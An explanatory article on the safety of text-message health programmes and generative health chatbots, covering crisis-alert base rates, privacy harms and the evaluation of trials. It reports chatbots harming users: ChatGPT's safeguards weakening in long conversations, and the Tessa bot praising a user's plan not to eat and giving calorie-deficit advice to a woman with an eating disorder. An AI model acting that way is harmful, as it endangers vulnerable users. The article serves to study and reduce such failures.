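In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It warned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are rare. The figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone suicidal.

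Two months earlier, as it faced a lawsuit over a teenager's death, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violated those safeguards. A test that sends one alarming message in a new chat would miss this failure. In October, OpenAI reported that in its own test, its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended more than 95% of the time in difficult long conversations. OpenAI has since replaced that model.

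A text programme can't fail in this way, because the fiftieth person to text "crave" gets the same reply as the first. But the people who talk to a generative agent for hours and tell it the most may have the least dependable protection.

### Who reads the alerts?

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when crises are rare. Suppose that 1,500 of every million conversations involve a crisis, the same proportion as OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users. A detector that flags 90% of the crises (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of the other conversations (its specificity) would raise 1,350 true alarms and 9,985 false ones.

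| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| No alert | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts, or about 12%, are for real crises. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary conversations, but these outnumber crises 666 to 1. On a helpline where one caller in five was in crisis, about 96% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. An accuracy figure from a clinic or a set of test messages can therefore be very misleading about how a detector will perform among the general public.

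If a trained person spends five minutes on each alert, the 11,335 alerts will take about 945 hours, or 135 seven-hour shifts. A service with a million conversations a day would therefore need 135 people every day to read the alerts, not counting phone calls to users. With fewer staff, the alerts would pile up as Keheala's calls did, and some users would wait for days.

Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the total to about 2,350 alerts, of which 57% would be real. But developers often reduce false alarms by making a detector less sensitive. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the detector would miss 450 crises instead of 150. Staff could also read the most alarming conversations first, much as the simulated Keheala algorithm selected people to call. That would help least with people who hide the danger they are in.

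The agent can also respond by itself, asking directly about suicide and offering a crisis line. A false alarm then does little harm, because most people can ignore a phone number they don't need. This response is better timed than the automatic reply in a text programme but, as with that reply, the person still has to make the call. Sending the police or an ambulance after every alert would be far worse, because it would mean about seven needless visits for each real crisis. A human reviewer could prevent most of those visits, but would still need to know where the user was. Graupensperger's team had arranged to phone participants, whereas a general-purpose chatbot may have only the user's email address.

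The 150 missed crises would be very hard to find because they are scattered among nearly 989,000 conversations that raised no alert, about one in every 6,600. A clinician who read 1,000 of those conversations at random would have about a 14% chance of finding even one.

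## What happens when a message reaches the wrong person or comes at the wrong time?

An accurate, kind and useful message can still do harm if the wrong person reads it or it arrives at the wrong time. Designers can't catch either problem by checking the wording, and the software usually records the message as successfully delivered in both cases.

In safetxt, the British trial in which texts failed to prevent sexually transmitted infections, the messages were about sexual health, which many people want to keep private. After a year, Free and colleagues asked recipients whether anyone else had read them. Of the 2,416 who answered, 342 (14.2%) said yes. Of those, 224 were happy about it, 83 were unsure and 35 were unhappy.

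About 1.4% of those who answered knew of an unwelcome reader. The true figure may be higher, because people can't report a reader they don't know about, and nearly a quarter of the safetxt group didn't answer. Many of the 224 had presumably shown the texts to a friend or partner themselves.

### Shared phones and HIV

Sharing a phone is much riskier when a text could reveal that the owner has HIV, and it is common in some of the places that use these programmes. In *Evaluation of an SMS-based mHealth intervention to enhance early infant diagnosis follow-up testing*, a study of reminders to have babies tested for HIV, 30 of 37 mothers shared their devices.

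Most of the people who received the texts didn't mind a relative reading them, often because the relative already knew. *Patient and health-care worker experiences of an HIV viral load intervention using SMS* reports a similar finding for a service that texted people their test results. About 58% of the patients interviewed shared a phone, all with someone who knew their status, and staff worried about disclosure more than patients did. But these patients had agreed to get the texts. Someone whose husband doesn't know their status has good reason to refuse, so may never appear in such a study.

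*Acceptability and feasibility of short message service to improve ART medication adherence* reports on focus groups in Ethiopia. One woman had not told her husband that she had HIV and feared that a text would reveal it. A widow with five children, two of whom knew her status, worried about who might read her messages while her phone was charging.

Keeping an illness private can take a lot of effort when reminders arrive by phone. In *The phone reminder is important, but will others get to know about my illness?*, a study of treatment reminders in South India, one participant got a call every Wednesday and a text every Sunday, and never put the phone down on those two days. Others told people the calls came from the phone company. These accounts show how much people feared disclosure, but not how often a message revealed someone's illness.

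Programmes can reduce the risk by revealing less in their texts. Two of 25 women in a Tanzanian pilot asked to leave because the texts contained the word "medication", according to *Feasibility of SMS to remind pregnant and breastfeeding women living with HIV to take antiretroviral treatment*. The health workers in *Lay health worker experiences administering a multi-level combination intervention* agreed with each woman beforehand that her text would remind her to come to "clinic" without naming the HIV clinic. WelTel's weekly text, "Mambo?", mentions neither medication nor a clinic.

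But a text too vague for a husband to understand may also be less helpful to his wife. *Developing contents for a digital adherence tool*, a study of young people with HIV in Tanzania, found that the wording they preferred depended on whether they shared a phone and who already knew they had HIV. A programme could ask about both when people enrol, but would need to ask again because relationships and living arrangements change.

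### Calls that may have led to violence

In Bangladesh, abortion is legal only to save a woman's life, but clinics may offer "menstrual regulation", a procedure to restart periods, up to 12 weeks after a woman's last one. *Unintended Consequences of mHealth Interactive Voice Messages* (Reiss, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of automated phone calls about contraception with 969 women who had just had this procedure. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive at least 11 recorded messages over four months. In one message, a "doctor apa" (female doctor) congratulated the woman on choosing the pill. The recording started when anyone answered the phone.

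The calls did not increase contraceptive use. But 11% of the women assigned to them reported that a husband or partner had physically hurt them during those four months, compared with 7% of the control group (adjusted odds ratio 1.97, interval 1.12 to 3.46). That is about one more woman reporting violence for every 23 assigned to the calls.

As a precaution, the researchers played each woman a sample message, asked what would happen if her husband or in-laws heard it, and advised her not to join if she had concerns. The recordings never mentioned the procedure or the clinic. Women could choose when to receive the calls and could press 5 to stop them.

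A husband might still have overheard a call, learned that his wife was using contraception, or suspected an affair because an unknown number kept ringing. If nobody answered, the software tried twice more at half-hour intervals. In later interviews, women said that sharing phones with husbands was common, though none reported violence resulting from the study.

The evidence is worrying but not conclusive. The control group got no calls, so the trial can't show whether any harm came from the content or the ringing. Women who got the calls may also have trusted the researchers more and been more willing to disclose violence. The team asked about three kinds of violence and found a clear difference in only one, which makes a chance result somewhat more plausible.

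When the researchers asked whether anything good or bad had happened because of the study, nobody mentioned violence. The difference in reported violence appeared only when they asked women whether a partner had hit, kicked or slapped them. A similar Cambodian trial reported no harm, but it used only the open question.

Other trials are more reassuring. Safetxt found partner violence equally common in both groups. *A randomized controlled trial of an intervention delivered by mobile phone app instant messaging*, conducted in Tajikistan, found no link between contraception messages and violence. However, both groups had the app, so the trial couldn't test whether the app itself was safe. Reiss and colleagues suggest having a person make sensitive calls, because a caller can check who has answered before explaining the call.

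### Baby messages after a baby has died

Maternal programmes time their messages by the due date or the baby's age. If a woman miscarries or her baby dies, she may keep getting advice on looking after the baby unless someone records the loss in the system. *Texting Condolences* (Unger, Kinuthia and John-Stewart, 2017) describes this problem in a Kenyan trial whose researchers had not anticipated how many women would lose a pregnancy or a child.

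They also estimated the scale of the problem in MomConnect, South Africa's national programme. It had messaged more than 700,000 women, and 33 of every 1,000 babies born in the country died before their first birthday. If mothers in the programme lost babies at the national rate, about 23,100 would be bereaved, not counting miscarriages and stillbirths. The programme has grown a great deal since. Almost 5 million mothers have registered since 2014, and the messages now continue until the child is two, according to the South African National Department of Health's *What is MomConnect?*

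When Unger and colleagues contacted women in their trial after a stillbirth or infant death, most wanted the messages to continue, and those who had been able to text a nurse wanted to keep doing so. Letting women text "STOP" ends the service, but these women needed it to continue with different messages.

The researchers therefore wrote a separate series of texts for bereaved women. In the first text, a named nurse offers condolences and invites the woman to come in with questions. Later texts suggest talking to friends or going for a walk, and one sent a month after the loss explains why it may be best to wait before another pregnancy. BiotechHunter's *Leveraging Interactive Text Messaging to Monitor and Support Maternal Health in Kenya* describes a later Kenyan programme with a built-in "infant loss track" to which women are moved.

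A programme still has to find out that a woman has miscarried. Mission Motherhood (2016), which supplies ready-made texts to maternal programmes, includes the message "Have you had a miscarriage?" and invites the woman to reply "yes" for help. The texts that follow tell her that she is not to blame and describe the signs of infection. A programme can send this question without knowing who has had a miscarriage, but it might frighten women whose pregnancies are going well.

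MomConnect asks women who opt out for their reason "so we can support you further", as the South African National Department of Health puts it. The options have included miscarriage, stillbirth and the loss of a baby. In 2016, about 532,000 women registered and 24,900 opted out. Roughly 7,200 of those who opted out (29%) gave one of those three reasons. At the national infant death rate, about 17,600 of the women who registered would lose a baby in its first year, not counting miscarriages and stillbirths. Some of those deaths would have come after the count ended, and some women may have chosen "other", but many bereaved women probably never reported their loss this way.

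MomConnect checks the start of a pregnancy more carefully than its end. To finish registering, a woman needs her expected delivery date and a clinic code, according to the South African National Department of Health's *How does it work?* A nurse gives her the code after confirming that she is pregnant. This should prevent many mistaken registrations, but it can't detect a miscarriage two months later.

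### When the record is no longer true

In all these cases, software acts on a record that is wrong, though it may once have been right. Someone enters a phone number, a due date or a preferred time at enrolment, and the programme uses it until someone corrects it. The person who could correct it may be grieving, afraid of whoever is holding the phone, or unaware that a correction is possible.

Phone numbers go out of date. *Feasibility and Acceptability of an Adapted Mobile Phone Message Program* reports that 21 of 30 former subscribers to maternal health messages in Afghanistan no longer had the phone or SIM card they had registered with, or it no longer worked. MomConnect's messages could run for 21 months, but women originally had no way to change their registered number. In 2017 it started cutting off numbers after five consecutive weeks of failed deliveries, which removed about 129,000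 users.

That rule can detect a dead number but not one reassigned to someone else, because messages to the new owner arrive normally. In a study reported in 2021, Kevin Lee and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University held 200 reassigned American numbers for a week. Nineteen still received sensitive calls or messages meant for previous owners, including reminders to refill prescriptions.

It is safer to link messages to a record that other people keep up to date, as the Nudge trial did with pharmacy refills. Unger and colleagues wanted a similar link between maternal programmes and local health workers, who often know when a baby has died. Such links take work to build, and they share sensitive information with more people.

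### What a chatbot transcript can reveal

A generative agent that waits for its user to write avoids some of these problems. It won't ring while a husband is holding the phone, and Reiss and colleagues suggest that a password-protected app could give women more privacy than calls. But a transcript may contain months of someone's fears, symptoms and arguments at home, far more than the one fact a reminder usually reveals. Anyone who can open the account can read it, including a partner who shares the login.

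Chatbot transcripts have also been exposed to the public. In 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations, some about mental health, appeared in Google searches. Users had created links to share them and ticked a box making them discoverable, but many seem not to have understood what that meant, and OpenAI soon removed the option. Weeks later, more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, also appeared in Google searches, though users had only pressed a share button. In early 2026, a security researcher found that the app Chat & Ask AI had left hundreds of millions of messages exposed, including questions about suicide.

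Deleting a conversation doesn't always get rid of it. In May 2025, a judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. That duty ended in September. In January 2026, another judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give its opponents 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute. Removing names helps, but someone who has described their job, town and illness may still be recognisable.

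Some disclosures are useful, since chat logs were the main evidence in many of the news reports of crises that Chung and colleagues reviewed. But when the user has died, relatives, lawyers and journalists decide what becomes public.

### Correcting an agent

A generative agent has an advantage over a text programme when circumstances change. A woman who has had a miscarriage can say so in her own words, without finding the right code or choosing from a list of reasons, and the agent can adjust its next reply. She can also say that she still wants help with her own recovery. No trial seems to have tested how reliably agents handle this, but current language models are well able to do it.

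If the agent has saved "pregnant, due in June" as a memory, it also needs to correct that entry as well as reply sympathetically, or it may ask about the baby in a later conversation. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on past conversations as well as saved facts. OpenAI warned in its instructions that deleting a conversation did not delete memories saved from it, so a woman who erased a painful chat could leave the out-of-date fact behind. Any separate programme that sends her weekly baby messages would need its own correction.

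## What happened when scripted services began to write their own replies?

Tessa, an American chatbot for preventing eating disorders, began with prewritten replies and later gained a feature that wrote its own. PROMPTS, a Kenyan text service for mothers, has made a similar change on a much larger scale. These services provide the closest evidence of what happens when software starts writing the replies, although nobody set them up as experiments.

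### Tessa's trial and its transcripts

Tessa's designers wanted a cheap substitute for the human moderators in Student Bodies, an online course that had reduced women's worries about their weight. Tessa's eight short conversations challenged the ideal of thinness and covered topics such as exercise, bingeing and critical comments. X2AI, now called Cass, provided the software.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 352 to the chatbot, Tessa, and 348 to a waiting list, according to The Hospitalist (2022). After six months, concern about weight and shape had fallen slightly further in the Tessa group, by 0.19 standard deviations (p = 0.04). The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high with Tessa (odds ratio 2.13, confidence interval 1.26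 to 3.59). Depression and anxiety changed about equally in both groups. Because the control group received no intervention, the trial can't show whether Tessa was better than other kinds of help.

The designers also reviewed more than 150,000 messages between Tessa and 2,409 users, about a third of them written by the users (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*). Tessa asked people when they had felt best about their bodies, and one answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." Tessa replied that it was "awesome" she could recognise a moment of confidence. Another user, asked for a small healthy eating goal, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back.

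Someone had written that praise for users who gave sensible answers. The team replaced most of it with neutral remarks, so Tessa would now thank the second user for thinking about the question. The new reply no longer praised her plan to starve herself, but it didn't challenge the plan either.

Some repairs caused new faults. After the team added an automatic reminder in January 2020, some users who texted "STOP" kept getting messages. By March the reviewers were finding only minor errors, but Chan and colleagues advised designers to keep reading transcripts after finishing a chatbot, because any later change might break something.

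The reading took at most 60 hours in total, or at least 2,500 messages an hour. Reviewers could presumably go that fast because they already knew most of Tessa's lines and only had to check whether each one fitted. They would have to read every reply from a generative agent as new.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, since it used an AI algorithm to judge whether a user's comment was positive or negative. But in the trial version, the algorithm only helped to choose among replies that people had written, so Tessa could send the wrong reply but could not write its own.

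### The upgrade and the diet advice

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had offered Tessa for free since February 2022, according to a WIRED report in the AI Incident Database. The Hospitalist reported at the time that NEDA planned to include people who had screened positive for an eating disorder. The designers had excluded such people from their study, so Tessa was about to reach a more vulnerable audience than the study's participants even before the software changed.

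Later that year, Cass added what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. In May 2023, NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It suggested "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat at most 2,000 calories a day, aiming for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000.

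Maxwell posted about the conversation online and sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours later, on 30 May. A doctor might give Tessa's advice to an overweight patient, but it can worsen an eating disorder.

NEDA accepted that the advice was harmful and against its policies, and Cass acknowledged that it had added the generative feature. Both organisations apologised, but they disagreed about much else.

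| Question | Cass's account | The other account |
|---|---|---|
| Did NEDA agree to the generative feature? | It was part of NEDA's contract | NEDA was never told and would have refused |
| Who wrote the advice in October 2022 to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit? | It was in Tessa's prewritten script | The designers say they did not write it |
| Did the generative feature give a bad answer earlier in 2023? | Yes, and Cass fixed it when NEDA complained | NEDA's chief executive did not know of the incident |

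NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, first said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa without any similar problem coming to light, according to The Washington Times (2023). In a VentureBeat report in the AI Incident Database, she put the number of users at 5,289. She also told VentureBeat that Cass had seen unusual activity, possibly an attack by malicious users or bots. An attack would not explain why Tessa gave diet tips to Maxwell, who had asked an ordinary question.

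The generative feature is the most likely source of the May advice, though nobody seems to have published the technical records that would confirm it. If Rauws is right about the snack advice, the scripted part of Tessa had also strayed from what its designers intended. We do not know how many users got diet tips or whether the tips made anyone ill. The case does show that a company can substantially change a chatbot while the chatbot keeps its name and reputation. The trial results applied to the 2021 version of Tessa, and users in 2023 had no easy way of knowing that they were talking to a different version.

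### Fifteen thousand questions a day

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, meant PROMPTS only to send mothers appointment reminders and surveys, but accidentally set it up with a number that could receive replies. Staff found out when women began texting questions, technology director Jay Patel told IDRC, a Canadian funder of development research. Patel recalls fewer than 100 questions a day at first. By September 2026 there were 15,000 a day, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026).

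Jacaranda automated its replies in stages. At first, nurses answered every message. When AI began to sort the questions, a person still checked its guidance, and Jacaranda allowed more automatic replies once it was confident that the model did at least as well as a human, according to Fast Forward's *Sathy Rajasekharan Is Transforming Maternal Health Care With AI*. AWS's *Jacaranda Health Case Study* describes a version that used Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, to prioritise messages and answer the less urgent ones. The current system, which uses Google's open Gemma models, answers common questions automatically and passes riskier ones to nurses, according to MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*.

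The software flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent and sends them to a separate queue instead of the AI, where a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her. Jacaranda's 18 nurses cover the service around the clock and also audit the automatic answers. At 15,000 questions a day, about 1,050 are flagged. If each nurse works five eight-hour shifts a week, about 13 are on duty on any given day, and each has roughly six minutes per urgent message if they do nothing else. That is tight but possible, partly because many flagged messages are probably minor.

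The other 13,950 messages a day, which the software doesn't flag, are the greater worry. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher, asked NPR what would happen if a woman described something urgent and the system treated it as routine. If that happened with one in every 1,000 unflagged messages, about 14 women a day would wrongly get a routine reply. AI4D, a programme that supports AI projects in developing countries, reports that 90% of PROMPTS's high-risk cases now reach hospital care. But if that figure covers only the cases the software recognised, it doesn't measure how many the software missed.

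PROMPTS has good trial evidence, but for an earlier version. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, report a trial with 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities. The researchers randomly chose which facilities would offer PROMPTS. Women at those facilities scored slightly higher (0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations) on knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care and newborn care. The researchers relied on what women told them by phone, and the trial was too small to detect effects on health itself.

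The trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs such as heavy bleeding (p = 0.096), the cases where a fast reply could matter most. The confidence interval runs from a very slight fall to a rise of 0.08 standard deviations, so a small benefit is possible.

Data collection ended in August 2022, three months before the launch of ChatGPT. Software already handled about 86% of questions by identifying each message's topic and sending automated guidance. Newer models probably understand more of what women write, and their answers may well be better. But the trial can't show this, just as Tessa's trial couldn't show how well its upgraded version would work.

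The handover from nurses to software also affects how quickly women get an answer. Williams (2026), in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*, reports that in 2024 Jacaranda noticed a small group of women who had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. Many were repeating a question because the model's confidence was too low for it to reply and no human had answered yet. Jacaranda trained the model on more topics so that it could answer more questions itself, and the delays shrank. Software was now answering questions it had previously left to nurses, so whether the change was an improvement depends on how good the new answers were.

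### Letting the model read but not decide

Other services give language models a narrower job. Noora Health, a non-profit that trains families in Indian hospitals to care for patients, receives more than 50,000 medical questions a month. Its nurses answer the routine ones and send emergencies for immediate care. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes how the team first gave a language model a list of danger signs and asked it to pick out the emergencies. The team came to think that the model was both interpreting the message and making the clinical decision. The system that replaced it, TRACE, uses written rules for the decision.

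A clinician can read the rules and, after a mistake, see which one applied. But the rules can't help if the model misreads the message, and these messages are hard to interpret because they are short and often mix languages.

*MATRI* (2026) describes a more ambitious addition to a scripted WhatsApp service for pregnant women in India. Women kept asking questions that the script couldn't answer. The new assistant answers routine questions from trusted information in English, Hindi or Assamese, and tells women with worrying symptoms to seek care. The researchers tested it on 781 questions from real users. The test shows how the assistant handles women's own wording, but not what they do after reading the answer.

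A language model can also draft replies for a health worker to check. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries* compared answers that Nigerian health workers wrote with and without ChatGPT's help. Across 1,080 replies, clinicians rated the assisted ones higher on every measure, with the largest gains in completeness and empathy. Checking each draft can catch errors before the patient sees them, but it takes time, and workers may check less carefully after seeing many good drafts.

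### Do generated words work better than written ones?

Few trials have tested this directly, and they have shown no clear advantage for generated text. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. They randomly assigned the parents to a three-minute conversation with one of two generative chatbots, to official health information, or to no message. Compared with no message, the chatbots raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. But neither chatbot did better than the official text, and the more conversational one did worse.

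Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* reported that the chatbots' effect soon faded. The effect of the official text, by contrast, lasted through a follow-up at 45 days. Both effects were on stated intentions, and the chatbot conversations lasted only three minutes. Still, the official text was a much tougher comparison than a waiting list.

Woebot's makers compared a generative version of their chatbot with the scripted one in a two-week trial that randomly assigned 160 adults to one or the other (Campellone et al., 2025). The generative version responded with suitable empathy more often (98% against 69%), but the two groups reported similar satisfaction and a similar bond with the chatbot. The researchers recorded no serious adverse events, though the trial was too small and short to compare effects on mental health.

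In the Limbic Care trial, too, people used the generative app far more than a workbook but improved no more with it. Better conversation may still help people whom scripts serve badly, such as the woman who told Tessa that she felt best when her bones showed. A trial average could easily miss a benefit to so few people.

### How safeguards work, and how they fail

Developers can limit what a generative agent writes in several ways. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 generative chatbots for mental health and found that 12 used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. The makers of VCounselor, one of the 12, used only 80 counselling cases.

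Fine-tuning makes some kinds of reply more likely, but it doesn't rule out the others. A message unlike any of the examples may still get a poor answer, and 80 cases leave out many of the messages users might send. The examples also have to suit the users. Wellness Buddy, a chatbot for Kenyan students, was trained on public conversations that nobody had adapted for Kenya.

Nine of the 21 relied at least partly on prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each message. Prompts are easy to change, but models don't always follow them. Olisaeloka and colleagues found the most visible failures among chatbots that depended mainly on prompts. They conclude that systems with several layers of protection did better, but this comes from comparing different studies, and in some of them the researchers hardly looked for failures.

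Retrieval limits the model more tightly. The software searches a library of approved answers for one that fits the user's question, and the model sends or rewords it. The review describes four chatbots that worked this way, and Limbic Care also takes specific therapeutic information from a checked library. Retrieval can fail in at least three ways. The software may choose the wrong answer, as the scripted Tessa did, or the model may change the meaning when it rewords the right one. The library may also contain no suitable answer. In that case the generative Woebot let the model write one, while the chatbot TeaBot could decline to answer when its confidence was low. Declining is safer when the question is about a drug dose, but a user who gets "I don't know" too often will probably go to a general-purpose chatbot.

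Filters check the user's messages, the model's replies, or both. Woebot had the most thorough system in the review. One classifier screened what the user wrote, and others checked the model's reply for hate, sexual violence and self-harm before the user saw it. But filters are built to catch the kinds of harm their designers had in mind. The advice Tessa gave Maxwell contained no hate, violence or mention of self-harm, so a general-purpose filter might well have let it through. To stop it, someone would have needed to specify that calorie targets are dangerous for these users.

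The last approach is to mix scripts and generation. Woebot and Clare, another therapy chatbot, used rules to choose a fixed exercise and let the model talk the user through it. The system that bypassed ChatGPT in a crisis used prewritten replies only for risky subjects. The weak point is the software that decides whether a message gets a scripted or a generated reply. If it misclassifies a dangerous message as small talk, the user never sees the scripted reply.

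Inconsistent answers also complicate all of these safeguards. Penn LDI describes a test in which language models often changed their medical recommendations when researchers repeated an identical prompt. A reviewer who approves a generated answer therefore can't be sure that the next user will get the same one. Developers can reduce this variation by adjusting the model's settings, or avoid it by sending approved answers word for word, but the second approach makes the service much like a scripted one.

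### What the model knows and what people learn from it

Language models can now answer many medical questions well. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* used 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda to compare five models with local clinicians. On a sample of 524 questions and answers, experts rated the top two models, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, about 4.5 out of 5. Both are now well behind the best current models.

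Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports a harder test, in which an AI system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time. The physicians did so 36% of the time, although they could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians.

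An Oxford-led trial shows how much of a language model's medical knowledge can fail to reach a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

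When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%.

Some of the loss happened because people left important symptoms out of their messages. The model's replies included a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, but often alongside wrong ones, and many people didn't pick it out. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one received advice to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

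The Oxford and Microsoft results are compatible. Microsoft's system selected its questions and got an answer from the simulated case each time, while the ordinary people in the Oxford trial had to decide what to mention without knowing which details mattered. Women who text PROMPTS or Noora Health are in the same position as the Oxford participants, often with less space to explain themselves.

The Oxford team tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. Current models know more and are better at asking follow-up questions, so people would probably do better with them, but no comparable trial of them seems to have appeared yet. The nurse in the Zimbabwean circumcision service asked men about their symptoms from a script instead of waiting for them to mention the right one. An agent could do the same, which might help, but it would still have to make its conclusion clear enough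 for a frightened person to act on.

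## How should a conversational health agent be tested and monitored?

The Oxford trial showed that people may not benefit from a language model even when it can answer correctly. Developers therefore need to test a health agent on the people who will use it, and follow them for long enough to see what happens to their health. The text-message trials show why most of the necessary precautions are worthwhile, but they offer less guidance on what to do if the agent changes during the test.

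### Outcomes, harms and comparisons

A trial should measure health directly as well as asking people about it. In safetxt, the British sexual-health trial, 66% of people who got the texts said they had taken a test before first having sex with their newest partner. Free and colleagues could confirm this from clinic records for only 39%. Some people may have tested elsewhere, but the gap is large enough that trials shouldn't depend on what people say. Direct measurement costs more, and safetxt still lacked laboratory results for a quarter of participants. Pharmacy and hospital records are cheaper and include people who ignore questionnaires, but they miss people who suffer without seeking care.

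Depression has no laboratory test. In November 2025, a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed how to evaluate generative agents for mental health. Its members wanted trials to measure daily functioning as well as symptom scores, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Researchers could also use hospital records of self-harm, or interviews by assessors who don't know which group a person is in.

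Before the trial starts, researchers should list the ways the programme could backfire. For an agent meant to reduce drinking, the list should include increased drinking. Safetxt detected extra infections only because it was already measuring infections. Adding a harm may require only a few more survey questions, but the list should be short because a long one will produce false alarms by chance.

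Researchers should also count bad replies and bad outcomes separately. None of the 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed defined an adverse event. The team testing the generative Woebot recorded four instances of "undesired behaviour", including a message that endorsed being hungover, while Therabot's team counted inappropriate medical advice. These are software faults that may not have hurt anyone. The safetxt messages had no obvious faults, but infections were more common among the people who received them than in the control group.

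Reporting guidelines help only a little here. They cover what researchers publish and can't make a company run a trial. Under the CONSORT guidance on harms, researchers should report how they defined harms and collected data on them, but each team chooses its own definitions, which Gómez Bergin and colleagues consider a likely cause of underreporting. Under CONSORT-AI, an extension from 2020, researchers should also state which version of an AI system they tested and describe any analysis of its errors.

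The safetxt results also show why a trial needs a comparison group. Among people who got the texts, the share reporting two or more partners in the past year fell from 84% to 57%, and condom use at the most recent sex rose from 24% to 34%. The control group also improved, by about half as much on condoms (from 26% to 31%) and by slightly more on partners (from 83% to 55%). People join these trials just after an infection, when many are about to change their behaviour anyway, so without a control group the texts would have seemed more effective than they were.

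A waiting list is a weak comparison. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the agency's advisers thought it "may not be ideal". Comparing the agent with a workbook, a scripted chatbot or plain text messages would show whether the generative part adds anything, but the difference will probably be smaller, so the trial needs more people.

### Who watches, and who takes part

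Safetxt's steering committee checked the overall infection rate after 546 people had completed the year, and enlarged the trial from 5,000 people to 6,250 because infections were rarer than expected. But it saw only the combined figure, so it could not have noticed that one group was doing worse.

An independent committee should see each group's results separately and follow rules the researchers wrote in advance, because a bad result is easy to explain away once it has appeared. SPOT, the trial of an online course for people with suicidal thoughts, showed that these checks must include everyone who was randomly assigned, even those who refused the programme. The data must also arrive in time to act on. Each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm, so the first response to a warning sign should usually be to pause and investigate rather than to end the trial.

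Trials should include people at high risk, with support. Five of the studies in Olisaeloka's review excluded people with suicidal thoughts, and Therabot's trial also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. The FDA's advisers wanted as few exclusions as possible and suggested evaluating agents in steps, starting under clinicians' supervision. A team could start with a few dozen people and a clinician reading every conversation, then admit people at higher risk, and only later reduce the supervision. This is expensive, but otherwise the first high-risk users will be members of the public whom nobody is monitoring.

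Trials should keep following participants after they lose access to the agent, because researchers can't tell until then whether people have come to depend on it. One team in Gómez Bergin's review kept asking about side effects for three months after its programme ended. Taher and colleagues point out that therapists usually spend some of the last sessions preparing patients for the end of treatment. An agent could do the same, and a trial could compare a gradual ending with an abrupt one.

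Finally, people need an easy way to stop using the agent without leaving the study, as participants had in the safetxt trial. Some people who might have benefited will stop, but the researchers can still find out what happened to them. Developers should test the stop command after every update, because Tessa's stop command failed for some users after a change to its reminders.

### When the model changes during the trial

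Safetxt recruited people for more than two and a half years, and its last recruit could get the same texts as its first. Over a similar period, a company might replace the model behind a generative agent several times, by choice or because its supplier withdrew the old one. Lenz (2026) warns in *Regulating a Moving Target* that performance can also drift without any distinct change. This could happen if users begin asking about a new drug that the agent has little information about.

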